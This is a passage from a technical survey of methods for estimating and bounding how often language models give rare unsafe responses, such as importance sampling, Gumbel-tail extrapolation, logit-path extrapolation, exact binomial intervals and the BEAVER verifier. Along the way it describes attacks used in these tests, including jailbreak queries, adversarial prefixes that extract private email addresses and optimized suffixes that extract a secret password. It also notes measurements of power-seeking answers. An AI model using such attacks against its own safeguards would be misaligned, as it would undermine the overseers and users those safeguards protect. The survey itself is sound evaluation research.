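Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, from Stephen Zhao and colleagues (2024), instead learns a function that predicts from a partial response whether the event will occur, and uses it to steer the next tokens. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, its mean estimate for toxic stories was within 11% of the reference. On the harmful requests, its estimates were 54% and 79% too low in the two more common categories, and the method found no failures in the third. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for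 Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026), from some of the same researchers, develops a multilevel version, which they too class as needing a proposal distribution.

Dorman and colleagues replace the hard thresholds with a gradual preference. Their chain cuts and rewrites responses, sampling them in proportion to $p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}$, where $p(y)$ is the model's own probability for the response and $\phi(y)$ is a measure whose extreme values are favored. Running the chain at several values of $\lambda$ gives overlapping samples that reach progressively further into the tail, and a standard formula from physics combines them into one estimate. They studied how often a story model writes text that is very hard to read or very improbable, using a model with eight million parameters, small enough that they could generate millions of samples. Neither event involves harmful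 content, and they kept the prompt fixed.

Weighted ensembles could extend to paraphrases more easily than the other methods, because a rewriter, like the target model, writes one token at a time. A tester could treat the rewriter's wording and the target model's response as a single path, with pauses in both parts. The total weight of the unsafe responses would be an unbiased estimate of the average rate, and the tester wouldn't need reversible moves or the probability of any wording. The precision would depend on whether the first half of a wording helps predict how the target model will respond, which the published experiments don't test.

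## Extrapolating from the worst wordings observed

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a modest sample of queries, whereas importance sampling and splitting have to produce the rare failures, or something close to them, to count them. They measure the per-wording rate, $e(x)$, for each query in the sample, see how quickly the highest rates climb as the sample grows, and extend that trend to a much larger number of queries. They mainly forecast the worst-wording rate, but they also use the same fitted tail to forecast the share of wordings whose rate exceeds a threshold and the chance of at least one unsafe response.

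### A line through the ten highest scores

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 wordings, one wording in 100 has a rate of at least $10^{-5}$ and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least $10^{-3}$. Testing ten times as many wordings thus multiplies the worst rate by 100. If that continued, the worst of 100,000 wordings would have a rate of 10, which is impossible for a probability. Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each rate to a score that can take any value:

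$$\psi(x) = -\log\bigl(-\log e(x)\bigr).$$

A rate of $10^{-5}$ has a score of $-2.44$, a rate of $10^{-3}$ has $-1.93$, and a rate of 0.5 has 0.37. The score goes to infinity as the rate approaches 1, so any forecast score converts back to a rate below 1.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of wordings that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

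$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate $e(x)$ for each of $m$ test wordings and convert the rates to scores.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and treat the $i$-th highest as the score that a share $i/(m+1)$ of all wordings exceeds.
3. Fit $a$ and $b$ by ordinary least squares.
4. Set $S = 1/n$ and solve for the score that one wording in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$. The forecast rate is $\exp(-e^{-\psi_n})$.

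Suppose the ten highest scores in the invented test lie exactly on a line through the two points above. Then $a \approx -4.51$ and $b \approx -15.6$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ adds 0.51 to the score, which multiplies the logarithm of the rate by 0.6.

| Wordings ($n$) | Score | Base-10 logarithm of the rate | Worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.44 | −5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | −3 | 0.1% |
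| 10,000 | −1.42 | −1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.91 | −1.08 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.40 | −0.65 | 22% |

The first two rows describe the test, and the other three are forecasts. No wording in the test failed more often than about once in 1,000 tries, but the worst of 100,000 wordings is forecast to fail about once in 12 tries.

### What extreme value theory supplies

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that if the maximum of $n$ independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges to a fixed distribution as $n$ grows, that distribution must have one of three forms. The Gumbel form arises when the tail falls off roughly exponentially, the Fréchet form when it is heavier, and the Weibull form when the values have an upper limit that they approach gradually. The "Gumbel-tail method"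 gets its name from the fact that the logarithm of a Gumbel distribution's survival function is nearly linear in the upper tail.

The theorem doesn't determine which form applies to the scores of paraphrases. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with scaling laws for model training, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used. They liken drawing more queries to adding optimization steps. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it.

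The Gumbel form also does not guarantee that the line stays straight as far as a tester needs. Normally distributed scores have Gumbel maxima too, but the logarithm of their survival function keeps curving downward. If the scores in the example were normal and matched the first two rows of the table, the worst rate among 100,000 wordings would be about 4.3%, and the straight-line forecast would be almost twice as high. If the tail were heavier than exponential, the forecast would be too low. The method also assumes that the ten highest test scores already belong to the tail, and that the test and deployment wordings are independent draws from the same distribution.

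### A hundred thousand queries on each subject

The main experiment covered ten chemical and nine biological subjects, with one dangerous question for each. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries per subject, all from the same instructions. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been trained to refuse.

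This is closer to a study of paraphrases than most work on rare events, because all the queries on a subject are meant to elicit the same answer. But the instructions required specific, detailed contexts, so many queries add a scenario to the question, and Jones and colleagues don't report checking that all the queries on a subject make the same request.

They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared each forecast with the actual maximum in a separate set. As a baseline, they also fitted a normal curve to all the test scores, which they call the log-normal method. The next table gives some of the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 2 means a forecast 100 times too high or too low.

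| Test queries | Queries forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.37 | 2.26 |

With 100 test queries, the two methods were about equally bad. Ten scores are then a tenth of the sample, which is too large a share to represent the tail well. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal.

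The Gumbel-tail forecast was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. Its typical error was 50-fold, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude. However, a set of 100,000 queries allows only one test of that length per subject and model, so the 86% rests on at most 76 forecasts if these forecasts covered the same subjects and models.

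Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst rate in 34% of cases and the log-normal in 72%. The methods differed more when estimating the share of queries above a threshold, where a moderate error in a high rate can lead to a very large error in how many queries reach it. The average error in that share was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method and 3.7 for the log-normal.

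Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack queries under a fixed budget. They picked the better model 63% of the time. Always choosing the model that was better in most cases would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' worst rates differed by more than a factor of 100, their choice was right 79% of the time.

In another experiment, they varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and kept the user's question fixed. They forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, to a multiple-choice question. The average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When they averaged over sets of ten questions or used similar summaries, the log-normal method had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.06 against 0.07).

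### A fixed sentence in place of a judge

In most of these tests, $e(x)$ was the probability that the model would give one exact sentence, not the probability of an unsafe response. Jones and colleagues wrote one such sentence per subject, each containing a dangerous fact. Computing its probability takes a single pass through the model and gives an exact value even at $10^{-20}$, so they could score 100,000 queries with little compute. But this measure ignores every other way of conveying the fact, so the highest-scoring query may be the one whose phrasing best matches the sentence, not the one most likely to get a harmful answer.

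Some tests used only the probability of the sentence's key word, given that the model had already written the words before it. These probabilities are higher, but they exclude the point at which a safety-trained model would normally refuse. They apply to attacks in which the attacker can write the start of the model's response.

A smaller experiment measured something closer to the real quantity. Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries per subject and measured how often responses to each query contained the key word anywhere. They kept only subjects for which every query in a first batch of 100 had a rate below 0.5. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5, while using the highest rate in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about three. When the worst rate was below 0.5 in the test but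 above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

This is the best evidence that the method works on sampled responses, but it covers only rates of 0.2% or more, the lowest that the sampling could measure. A query with no observed failures has a score of minus infinity, which can't go into the fit, so ten queries must each fail at least once before the method can extrapolate. A response can also contain the key word without being harmful.

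### Predicting the worst of the remaining rewordings

Angell and colleagues had importance-sampling estimates for 7,725 rewordings, 25 for each of 309 requests, and used 30% of them to predict the highest rate in the rest. They describe this as extreme value theory, but they didn't fit a Gumbel tail. If $\hat F(\tau)$ is the share of the evaluation set with an estimated rate of at most $\tau$, their prediction is

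$$\Pr\Bigl(\max_{1\le i\le n} e(x_i) > \tau\Bigr) \approx 1 - \hat F(\tau)^n .$$

The predictions were close to the observed results at different thresholds. But the formula only interpolates within the observed range, so it can't predict a rate higher than any in the evaluation set. For a threshold just below the highest evaluation rate, the predicted chance that some deployment query exceeds it is about 90%. Just above that rate, the prediction drops to zero. The simulated deployment was also only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set (about 5,400 queries compared with about 2,300), whereas Jones and colleagues forecast over a hundredfold increase.

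Because the split was random, nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. The experiment therefore predicts results for new wordings of familiar requests, as a tester of paraphrases would want to do. But it pools 309 requests, and the riskiest few probably determine the maximum. A test for a single request would use its seven or eight evaluation wordings to predict the worst of the other 17 or 18.

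The same proposal distribution also produced the estimates on both sides of the split. If it missed some kind of unsafe response, the estimates would be too low on both sides, and the predictions could still match them.

### Ten points and a built-in bias

A Gumbel-tail forecast depends heavily on the ten highest scores, and most of all on the highest. In the invented test, raising only the top wording's rate from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ changes the forecast for 100,000 wordings from 8% to 43%. Lowering it to the second-highest wording's rate, about $3 \times 10^{-4}$, changes the forecast to 4%. Even if the tail were exactly straight, the gap between the two highest scores would be at least as wide as in the 43% case in about 8% of tests, by chance alone.

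*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) calculates the forecast error when the straight-line relationship holds exactly. With 44 test prompts and 891 in deployment, the root-mean-square error is about 3.2 times the rise in score that occurs when wordings become rarer by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). That rise is 0.22 in the invented test, so an error of this size could turn a true worst rate of 8% into a forecast of 0.6% or 30%. The invented forecast has a larger ratio of deployment prompts to test prompts, so its error would be larger still.

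They also found that the usual fit to ten points is biased upward. On a logarithmic scale, the $i$-th highest of $m$ test scores is on average rarer than the share $i/(m+1)$ implies, and the gap is largest for the top score. This makes the forecast scores rise too quickly. When 44 test prompts are used to forecast the worst of 891, the average forecast is the score one would expect for the worst of about 2,400. The bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw overestimates more often than underestimates, and why the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. A tester can remove the bias by adjusting the assumed shares or the point where they read the forecast off the line, but the random error remains.

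### A kind of wording the test never drew

A more serious error occurs when the riskiest wordings are of a different kind from the rest. For example, the invented test could also draw on a style of wording that makes up one in 10,000 and gets an unsafe response 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 wordings has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case its ten highest scores give the same forecasts as in the table. But among 10,000 wordings, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a rate of 90%, while the forecast for the worst wording was 1.6%. A better curve wouldn't help, because the ordinary wordings contain no information about the other style.

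Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case. They told a small model to keep a password secret and wrote prompts that tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts ended with text that an algorithm had optimized against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually included none of these and a deployment of 891 prompts usually included some. As they intended, the forecasts were too low. When they drew the test only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment from the other families, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

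The problem also occurs with real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one illustrative case, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest score among 2,050 others. These prompts make many different requests. Rewordings of one request might be more uniform, but nobody has run the same test on them.

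One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its tail is easier to extrapolate. In the password test, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. A developer could do this before release, but an outside tester assessing a finished model could not. Training against a score can also make that score a worse measure of harm.

### Ceilings, finite sets and dependent queries

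The double logarithm keeps every forecast below 1, but it also implies that with enough wordings, some will have rates arbitrarily close to 1, which may be false. If the model always has a good chance of refusing, so that no wording has a rate above 30%, the scores cannot exceed $-0.19$. The line in the invented test passes that limit at about 2.6 million wordings and keeps rising.

The same thing happens when the wordings run out. A rewriter that can produce only 5,000 distinct texts has a fixed worst wording, and drawing from it 100,000 times can't produce a worse one. For the 25 rewordings of a request in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, the worst rate is the highest of the 25, and a forecast for 10,000 would refer to texts that don't exist. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem when they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from their 100,000,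 which they note slightly understates the chance of at least one failure.

Both methods also assume that queries are independent. If the ten highest test scores belong to near-copies of a single wording, the line is fitted to little more than one independent observation. In deployment, users copy one another's prompts, so a million queries may contain far fewer than a million independent draws. If users copy at random, a forecast for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ will be too high. If they copy the wordings that work, the number of draws no longer predicts how often the worst wordings will appear. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt.

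### Extending a trend from a less safe model

Another kind of extrapolation keeps the wording fixed and changes the model. Logit-path extrapolation, which dates from May 2026, combines the target with a less safe variant of it. At each token, the tester takes a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities, converts the result back to probabilities and samples from it. The variant's weight is $t$, so $t = 0$ is the target alone. The tester measures the failure rate at several values of $t$ where failures are common, fits a line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends it to $t = 0$.

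Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe at $t = 0.8$ and 1% at $t = 0.6$. A thousand responses at each setting are enough to estimate both rates. If the rate keeps falling tenfold each time $t$ drops by 0.2, the target's rate is $10^{-5}$.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to get the slope from a single setting. Their target is a model that developers have fine-tuned to avoid a failure, and they reverse the change that the fine-tuning made to the token probabilities. A number $\alpha$ sets how far they go: $-1$ is the fine-tuned model, 0 is the model before fine-tuning, and higher values go further in the same direction. If $P(\alpha)$ is the failure rate and $p_\alpha(y)$ the probability of a response $y$, then

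$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\alpha}\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y)\;\middle|\;y \text{ is a failure}\right].$$

The slope of the log failure rate is the average, over the sampled failures, of how quickly each one's log-probability changes with $\alpha$. One can compute these changes from the two models' token probabilities, so one batch of labelled responses is enough to estimate both the failure rate and its slope on the log scale. To decide where to sample, Reichherzer and colleagues scan many values of $\alpha$ without labelling any responses. They measure how far the output distribution has moved from the original model's and stop before this distance appears to level off.

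In their running example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at $\alpha = 4.5$, a rate of 12%. With an invented slope of 1.5, the fine-tuned model's rate would be $0.12 \times e^{-1.5 \times 5.5}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. A 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of 2.3, because the extrapolation covers a distance of 5.5 in $\alpha$.

They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with fixed prompts that asked for code, and counted a security flaw as a failure. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. The table shows four of the harder cases, in which the model wrote whole functions. Importance sampling used the same batch of responses, and the second column gives the share of the target's known failures that also appeared in that batch.

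| Rate by direct count | Failures covered | Extrapolation ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| $8.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |

When the batch lacked the target's usual failures, importance sampling gave estimates that were far too low. Extrapolation came closer, though in one case its estimate was still too low by a factor of eight. When the batch covered nearly all of the usual failures, importance sampling was the better method. Comparing the two estimates takes almost no extra work, and a large gap is a warning, but a tester without a direct count can't tell which estimate to believe.

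The logarithm of the failure rate may not follow a straight line. It must flatten as the rate nears 1, and a slope measured there gives too high an estimate for the target, so the procedure returns no estimate if more than half the batch fails. The curve also bends when failures take several forms. In the earlier example of a model that sometimes answers directly and sometimes refuses and then answers, direct answers become far more common in the unsafe variant, while answers after a refusal become rarer. A line fitted where failures are common would capture only the rate of direct answers, about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, and miss the $6 \times 10^{-6}$ from answers that follow a refusal.

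These experiments estimate $e(x)$ for one prompt at a time. The slope formula also holds when each response starts from a new wording drawn from the reference distribution, so in principle one batch could give the average rate, $\mu$. But the wordings that cause most of the failures may differ between the two ends of the line. In the earlier set of 10,000 wordings, the ten riskiest account for more than 99.5% of the average of $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$, and the other 9,990 each have a rate of $10^{-7}$. If a model were unsafe enough to fail often on all 10,000, those ten would rarely appear among its failures. Extrapolating the line would then give about $10^{-7}$, the rate for the other 9,990, which is roughly 200 times below the true average.

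## Bounds that hold with a stated confidence

Importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation can all be wrong by orders of magnitude without warning, because each gives only a best guess. A bound is the stronger claim that the rate is at most some number (an upper bound) or at least some number (a lower bound). Some bounds are certain, and others hold with a stated confidence, usually 95%. A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure that gives a true bound in at least 95% of repeated tests.

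Suppose a developer will tolerate an unsafe response once in 10,000 tries. The developer needs an upper bound below $10^{-4}$ to call the model safe, or a lower bound above $10^{-4}$ to call it unsafe. A lower bound of $10^{-9}$ is not enough for either conclusion, since the true rate could still be $10^{-8}$ or 1%.

### The exact binomial interval

Clopper and Pearson published the standard interval for a count of failures in 1934. If $k$ of $n$ independent trials fail, the 95% limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

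$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025 .$$

A count of $k$ or more would occur 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and a count of $k$ or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit.

With 10 failures in 10,000 trials, the estimate is $10^{-3}$ and the interval runs from $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$. The whole interval lies above the developer's limit of $10^{-4}$, so the model fails. With no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

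$$1 - 0.025^{1/10{,}000} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-4}.$$

The rule of three gives $3 \times 10^{-4}$ because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side, which is reasonable when only an upper bound matters. Either way, 10,000 safe responses are too few to show that the model meets the limit.

The interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a normal approximation, so its confidence is at least 95% for any rate and any $n$, provided the tester fixes $n$ in advance. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the limits jump whenever a failure appears, and that a tester who watches them and stops when they look favorable loses the guarantee. The interval applies to $e(x)$ if the tester repeated one wording, and to $\mu$ if each response had a fresh wording drawn from $D$.

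### Certifying a distribution of prompts

Several research groups now call this kind of test "certification". *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing these tests. The first line of a Lumos program sets the confidence level, the number of samples and the statistical method. The program also defines a graph whose nodes hold pieces of text and whose edges connect related pieces. The main part of the program picks nodes at random, with probabilities that the tester chooses, puts their text into a template and sends the result to the model. The last line records either whether the response was acceptable or a score for it.

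One program generates a three-turn conversation by taking a random walk through a graph of related harmful questions. The conversation passes only if all three responses are safe. Another program inserts extra instructions at random points in a fixed jailbreak.

Lumos runs the main part $n$ times from the same starting state, so that the results are independent and come from the same distribution. This works only if outside tools, such as the judge, keep no memory between runs and don't change during the test. A program could call a rewriter to produce paraphrases, but the rewriter would have to meet the same two conditions. A rewriter that lists 25 versions at once would break the first condition, and a hosted rewriter that its provider updates during the test would break the second.

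In a test with 200 simulated driving scenes, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL had to say whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. The 95% interval for its accuracy was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. Two hundred samples are more than enough to detect a change that large.

The privacy tests show what happens when failures may be rare. Chaudhary and colleagues took ten prompts that invite a model to complete a private email address, and put 50 random adversarial prefixes in front of each. These are not paraphrases, but the quantity is an average rate over a stated distribution, like $\mu$. Instead of sampling one response per prefix, they used a verifier, described below, to put limits on the probability of a safe response to each. They then combined the 50 results with the empirical Bernstein bound, which adds the following margin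 to the sample mean, or subtracts it:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

Here $V$ is the sample variance and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error, 0.025 for each side. For six of the ten prompts, the certified probability of a safe response from Qwen3-4B had a lower limit between 0.76 and 0.79 and an upper limit of 1.00. For three of the six, the lower limit was exactly 0.7913, the highest any model could get with 50 prefixes. If all 50 look perfectly safe, $V$ is zero, the second term is 0.2087, and the lower limit is $1 - 0.2087 = 0.7913$. For three other prompts the interval was 0 to 0.2087, which is the result when the model leaks an address almost every time.

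Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address, averaged over the ten adversarial prompts. The lower bound without the prefixes is also 24%, so the test doesn't show that the prefixes made leaks more likely.

Even in the best case, certifying an unsafe rate below $10^{-4}$ with this formula would take about 102,000 prefixes. The exact binomial interval would need about 37,000 safe responses to different prefixes. With only 50, its upper limit is 7.1%, because if 7.1% of prefixes always caused a leak, 50 random draws would miss all of them 2.5% of the time. Knowing the exact rate for each of the 50 would not help, because prefixes outside the sample could still cause leaks.

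### Adding up unsafe responses to one prompt

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can compute bounds that hold with certainty for a single prompt. The possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds one token. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on $e(x)$ even if the search misses some harmful responses, since each miss can only make the total smaller.

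To guide the search, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from an unrestricted model and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other to get a direction associated with harm. At each step, the algorithm extends the partial response that scores best on a combination of its probability and its similarity to that direction. When the judge labels a partial response harmful, the algorithm adds its probability to the total and stops extending it. The algorithm spends the second half of its budget completing the most promising unfinished responses with their most probable tokens.

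With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, the search found harmful responses in cases where plain Monte Carlo found none:

| Model and setting | Lower bound from the search | Exact binomial interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, temperature 1.0 | $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 to 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, temperature 0.2 | $3.8 \times 10^{-19}$ | 0 to 3.8% |
| Phi-4, temperature 1.0 | $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0 to 26.4% |

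The search proves that the models can fail and supplies examples that a developer could train against, but it doesn't show how often they fail. In the first row, the true rate could be anywhere from $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to about 5%. One also can't rank models by these figures, because a smaller lower bound may only mean that the search worked less well.

Stopping at a harmful beginning is valid only if the response stays harmful whatever follows. A list of forbidden words, the judge in three of the four experiments, meets this condition because later text can't remove a word that has already appeared. A classifier's label might change when the rest of the response is added. In that case, the tester could have the search complete every response before judging it, which would take more computation.

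### Resolving the most probable responses first

An upper bound requires accounting for the safe responses too. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that sorts the model's output distribution into safe, unsafe and unresolved parts. The unsafe part is a lower bound on the unsafe rate, and the unsafe and unresolved parts together are an upper bound. Both bounds hold with certainty for the chosen judge, which must be deterministic.

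BEAVER always works on the most probable unresolved item. If that item is a complete response, the judge labels it; otherwise, one call to the model divides its probability among the possible next tokens. In a toy example where the model writes shell commands and the judge forbids a few dangerous ones, 58% of the probability is known to be safe and 9% unsafe after eight calls. The remaining 33% is unresolved, so the unsafe rate is between 9% and 42%.

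The tester sets a tolerance, $\epsilon$, and the search stops when no unresolved item has a probability above $\epsilon$. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that builds the same kind of tree can reach a given tolerance with fewer model calls. The gap between the bounds can still be large when the tolerance is small, because many improbable responses can add up to a large probability. They measured this gap for Qwen3-4B, averaging over 300 prompts for each task.

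| Tolerance | Gap, insecure code | Gap, toxic text | Model calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 39% | 27% | 219 and 82 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 25% | 22% | 1,161 and 561 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 15% | 18% | 6,126 and 4,068 |

These responses had at most 32 tokens. Even at the finest tolerance, the average upper bound on the unsafe rate is at least 15%. If the gap for toxic text kept shrinking by about a fifth at each step, reaching $10^{-4}$ would take more than 30 further tenfold cuts in the tolerance, and each would require several times as many calls as the last. Part of the difficulty is that a model can refuse in countless ways, each with a tiny probability, so most of the safe probability stays unresolved even when the model almost always refuses. The gap was much smaller, at most 4.3% on average, when the response was an email address of up to 16 tokens.

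BEAVER's lower bounds aren't designed for rare failures either. If the total unsafe rate is $10^{-5}$, no unsafe response can have a probability above that, and a search that stops at $10^{-4}$ may not examine any of them. Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER classed more prompts as risky than their own implementation of the harm-guided search did. On toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, for example, BEAVER classed 47 of 50 prompts as risky and the harm-guided search classed 20. But "risky" there means an unsafe rate above 10%, so the comparison doesn't show which method would give the better lower bound at $10^{-7}$.

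Plain Monte Carlo is also a strong competitor at rates above 10%. BEAVER used about 595 model calls per prompt for Gemma's toxic text, enough to sample 18 ordinary responses of 32 tokens. If 12 of the 18 were unsafe, the exact binomial interval would put the rate above 41%. BEAVER has the advantage that its bounds are certain, but it doesn't take less compute.

### From one prompt to many wordings

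Wadhwa and colleagues extended BEAVER to distributions of prompts by pairing ordinary tasks with random adversarial instructions. They drew 300 pairs per task, counted those that BEAVER proved risky and computed an exact binomial interval for the share. For toxic text from Qwen3-4B, the count was 54 and the interval was 14% to 23%. This share is a version of $F(\tau)$, the share of wordings with a rate above $\tau$, with $\tau$ set at 10%.

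Only the lower end of that interval is a valid bound on the true share of risky prompts, because the count treats unresolved prompts as not risky. BEAVER proved 142 of the 300 safe and left 104 unresolved. Counting the unresolved prompts as risky gives 158 prompts and a valid upper limit of about 58%.

Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. Their method would extend to paraphrases if the tester knew the rewriter's token probabilities. The tester would sum $D(x)\,p(y|x)$ over every unsafe response $y$ that the search finds to a wording $x$, and the total would be a lower bound on $\mu$ that holds with certainty. The bound would probably be tiny. If each wording has a probability of $10^{-12}$ under $D$, a million wordings that always produce unsafe responses contribute only $10^{-6}$. The tester could instead draw wordings at random, find a lower bound for each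 and combine the bounds as Chaudhary and colleagues do. The result would hold only with a stated confidence, and the margin of error would exceed any small rate unless the sample were very large.

An upper bound on $\mu$ that holds with certainty is even harder to get, because the tester must assume that every unexamined wording always fails. In the earlier example of 10,000 equally likely wordings, skipping one adds $10^{-4}$ to the upper bound, nearly five times the true average. The tester would need a closed set of wordings, such as those generated by a template with known probabilities, and tight bounds on the failure rates of almost all of them.

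### The guarantee in SCARCE

SCARCE, the splitting method that scores responses by a guard model's activations, comes with a confidence guarantee. Let $P$ be the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

$$\hat P \le \frac{P}{\delta} \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta .$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, the estimate is at most 20 times the true rate. They call this an upper envelope, and a summary in their appendix says that the reported probability is a valid upper bound. It isn't an upper bound on the risk. Rearranging the inequality gives

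$$P \ge \delta\,\hat P ,$$

which is a lower bound. If the estimate is $10^{-5}$, the true rate is at least $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with 95% confidence, and it could be 1% or more.

The guarantee limits only overestimates. If the estimate is on average no higher than the truth, the ratio $\hat P/P$ has a mean of at most 1. Because the ratio can't be negative, it can't exceed 20 more than 5% of the time, or its mean would be above 1. Ville's inequality extends this argument to every step of the run at once, so the tester may stop early. The ratio can still be close to zero, and even an algorithm that always returned zero would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect against splitting's most dangerous error, which is to miss isolated failures and give too low an estimate.

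SCARCE's proof also relies on an assumption that can fail. At each intermediate step, SCARCE sets the threshold so that a fixed share of the sample passes, say a tenth, and uses that share as its estimate. The proof requires the true share to be at least a tenth, which Wang and colleagues concede is not guaranteed in general. With a finite sample, the true share falls below a tenth about half the time, even if all the samples are independent. With 20,000 independent samples per step, the shortfall would typically be about 2%, which is negligible compared with a factor of 20. Chains that have not moved far from their starting points could cause much larger errors.

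At the last step, the chains must have reached their target distribution, and the final event must be the failure itself. In the jailbreak experiment, the final event was instead a high score, and Wang and colleagues used a correction factor to convert the rate of high scores to a failure rate. The proof assumes this factor is known exactly, but it comes from a finite set of labelled examples and was badly wrong when the style of attack changed.

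### Can a black-box test certify a rate far below 1/n?

Suppose a tester can only send text and read responses, and all $n$ responses are safe. A model that never fails would produce this result, but an otherwise identical model that fails at a rate of $10^{-6}$ would also produce it in 99% of tests with 10,000 responses. A procedure that certified a rate below $10^{-6}$ after every clean test of this size would therefore be wrong about the second model 99% of the time. To limit that error to 5%, the certified bound must be at least about $3/n$, as in the rule of three. This limit comes from the data, so replacing Clopper and Pearson's formula with another cannot remove it.

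The argument applies only to upper bounds, since a single failure proves that a model can fail. It also assumes that the tester sees only text. If the tester can also see token probabilities, BEAVER can put an upper bound on the failure rate for one prompt without random sampling, though its bounds are still far too wide for rare failures.

Importance sampling can give a tighter bound than plain Monte Carlo if the tester knows that the proposal makes every unsafe response much more likely than the target does. Suppose the tester knew that each one was at least 1,000 times as likely under the proposal. Each unsafe response would then have an importance weight of at most 0.001, and 10,000 safe responses from the proposal would put the target's rate below $0.001 \times 3/10{,}000 = 3 \times 10^{-7}$. But the bound depends on the largest weight of any unsafe response. In the earlier example with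 two kinds of unsafe response, the neglected kind had a weight of 6, so the same calculation would give $18/n$, worse than plain Monte Carlo. Drawing a share $\alpha$ of whole responses from the target guarantees that no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$, but $1/\alpha$ is at least 1, so this guarantee alone can't give a tighter bound than plain Monte Carlo.

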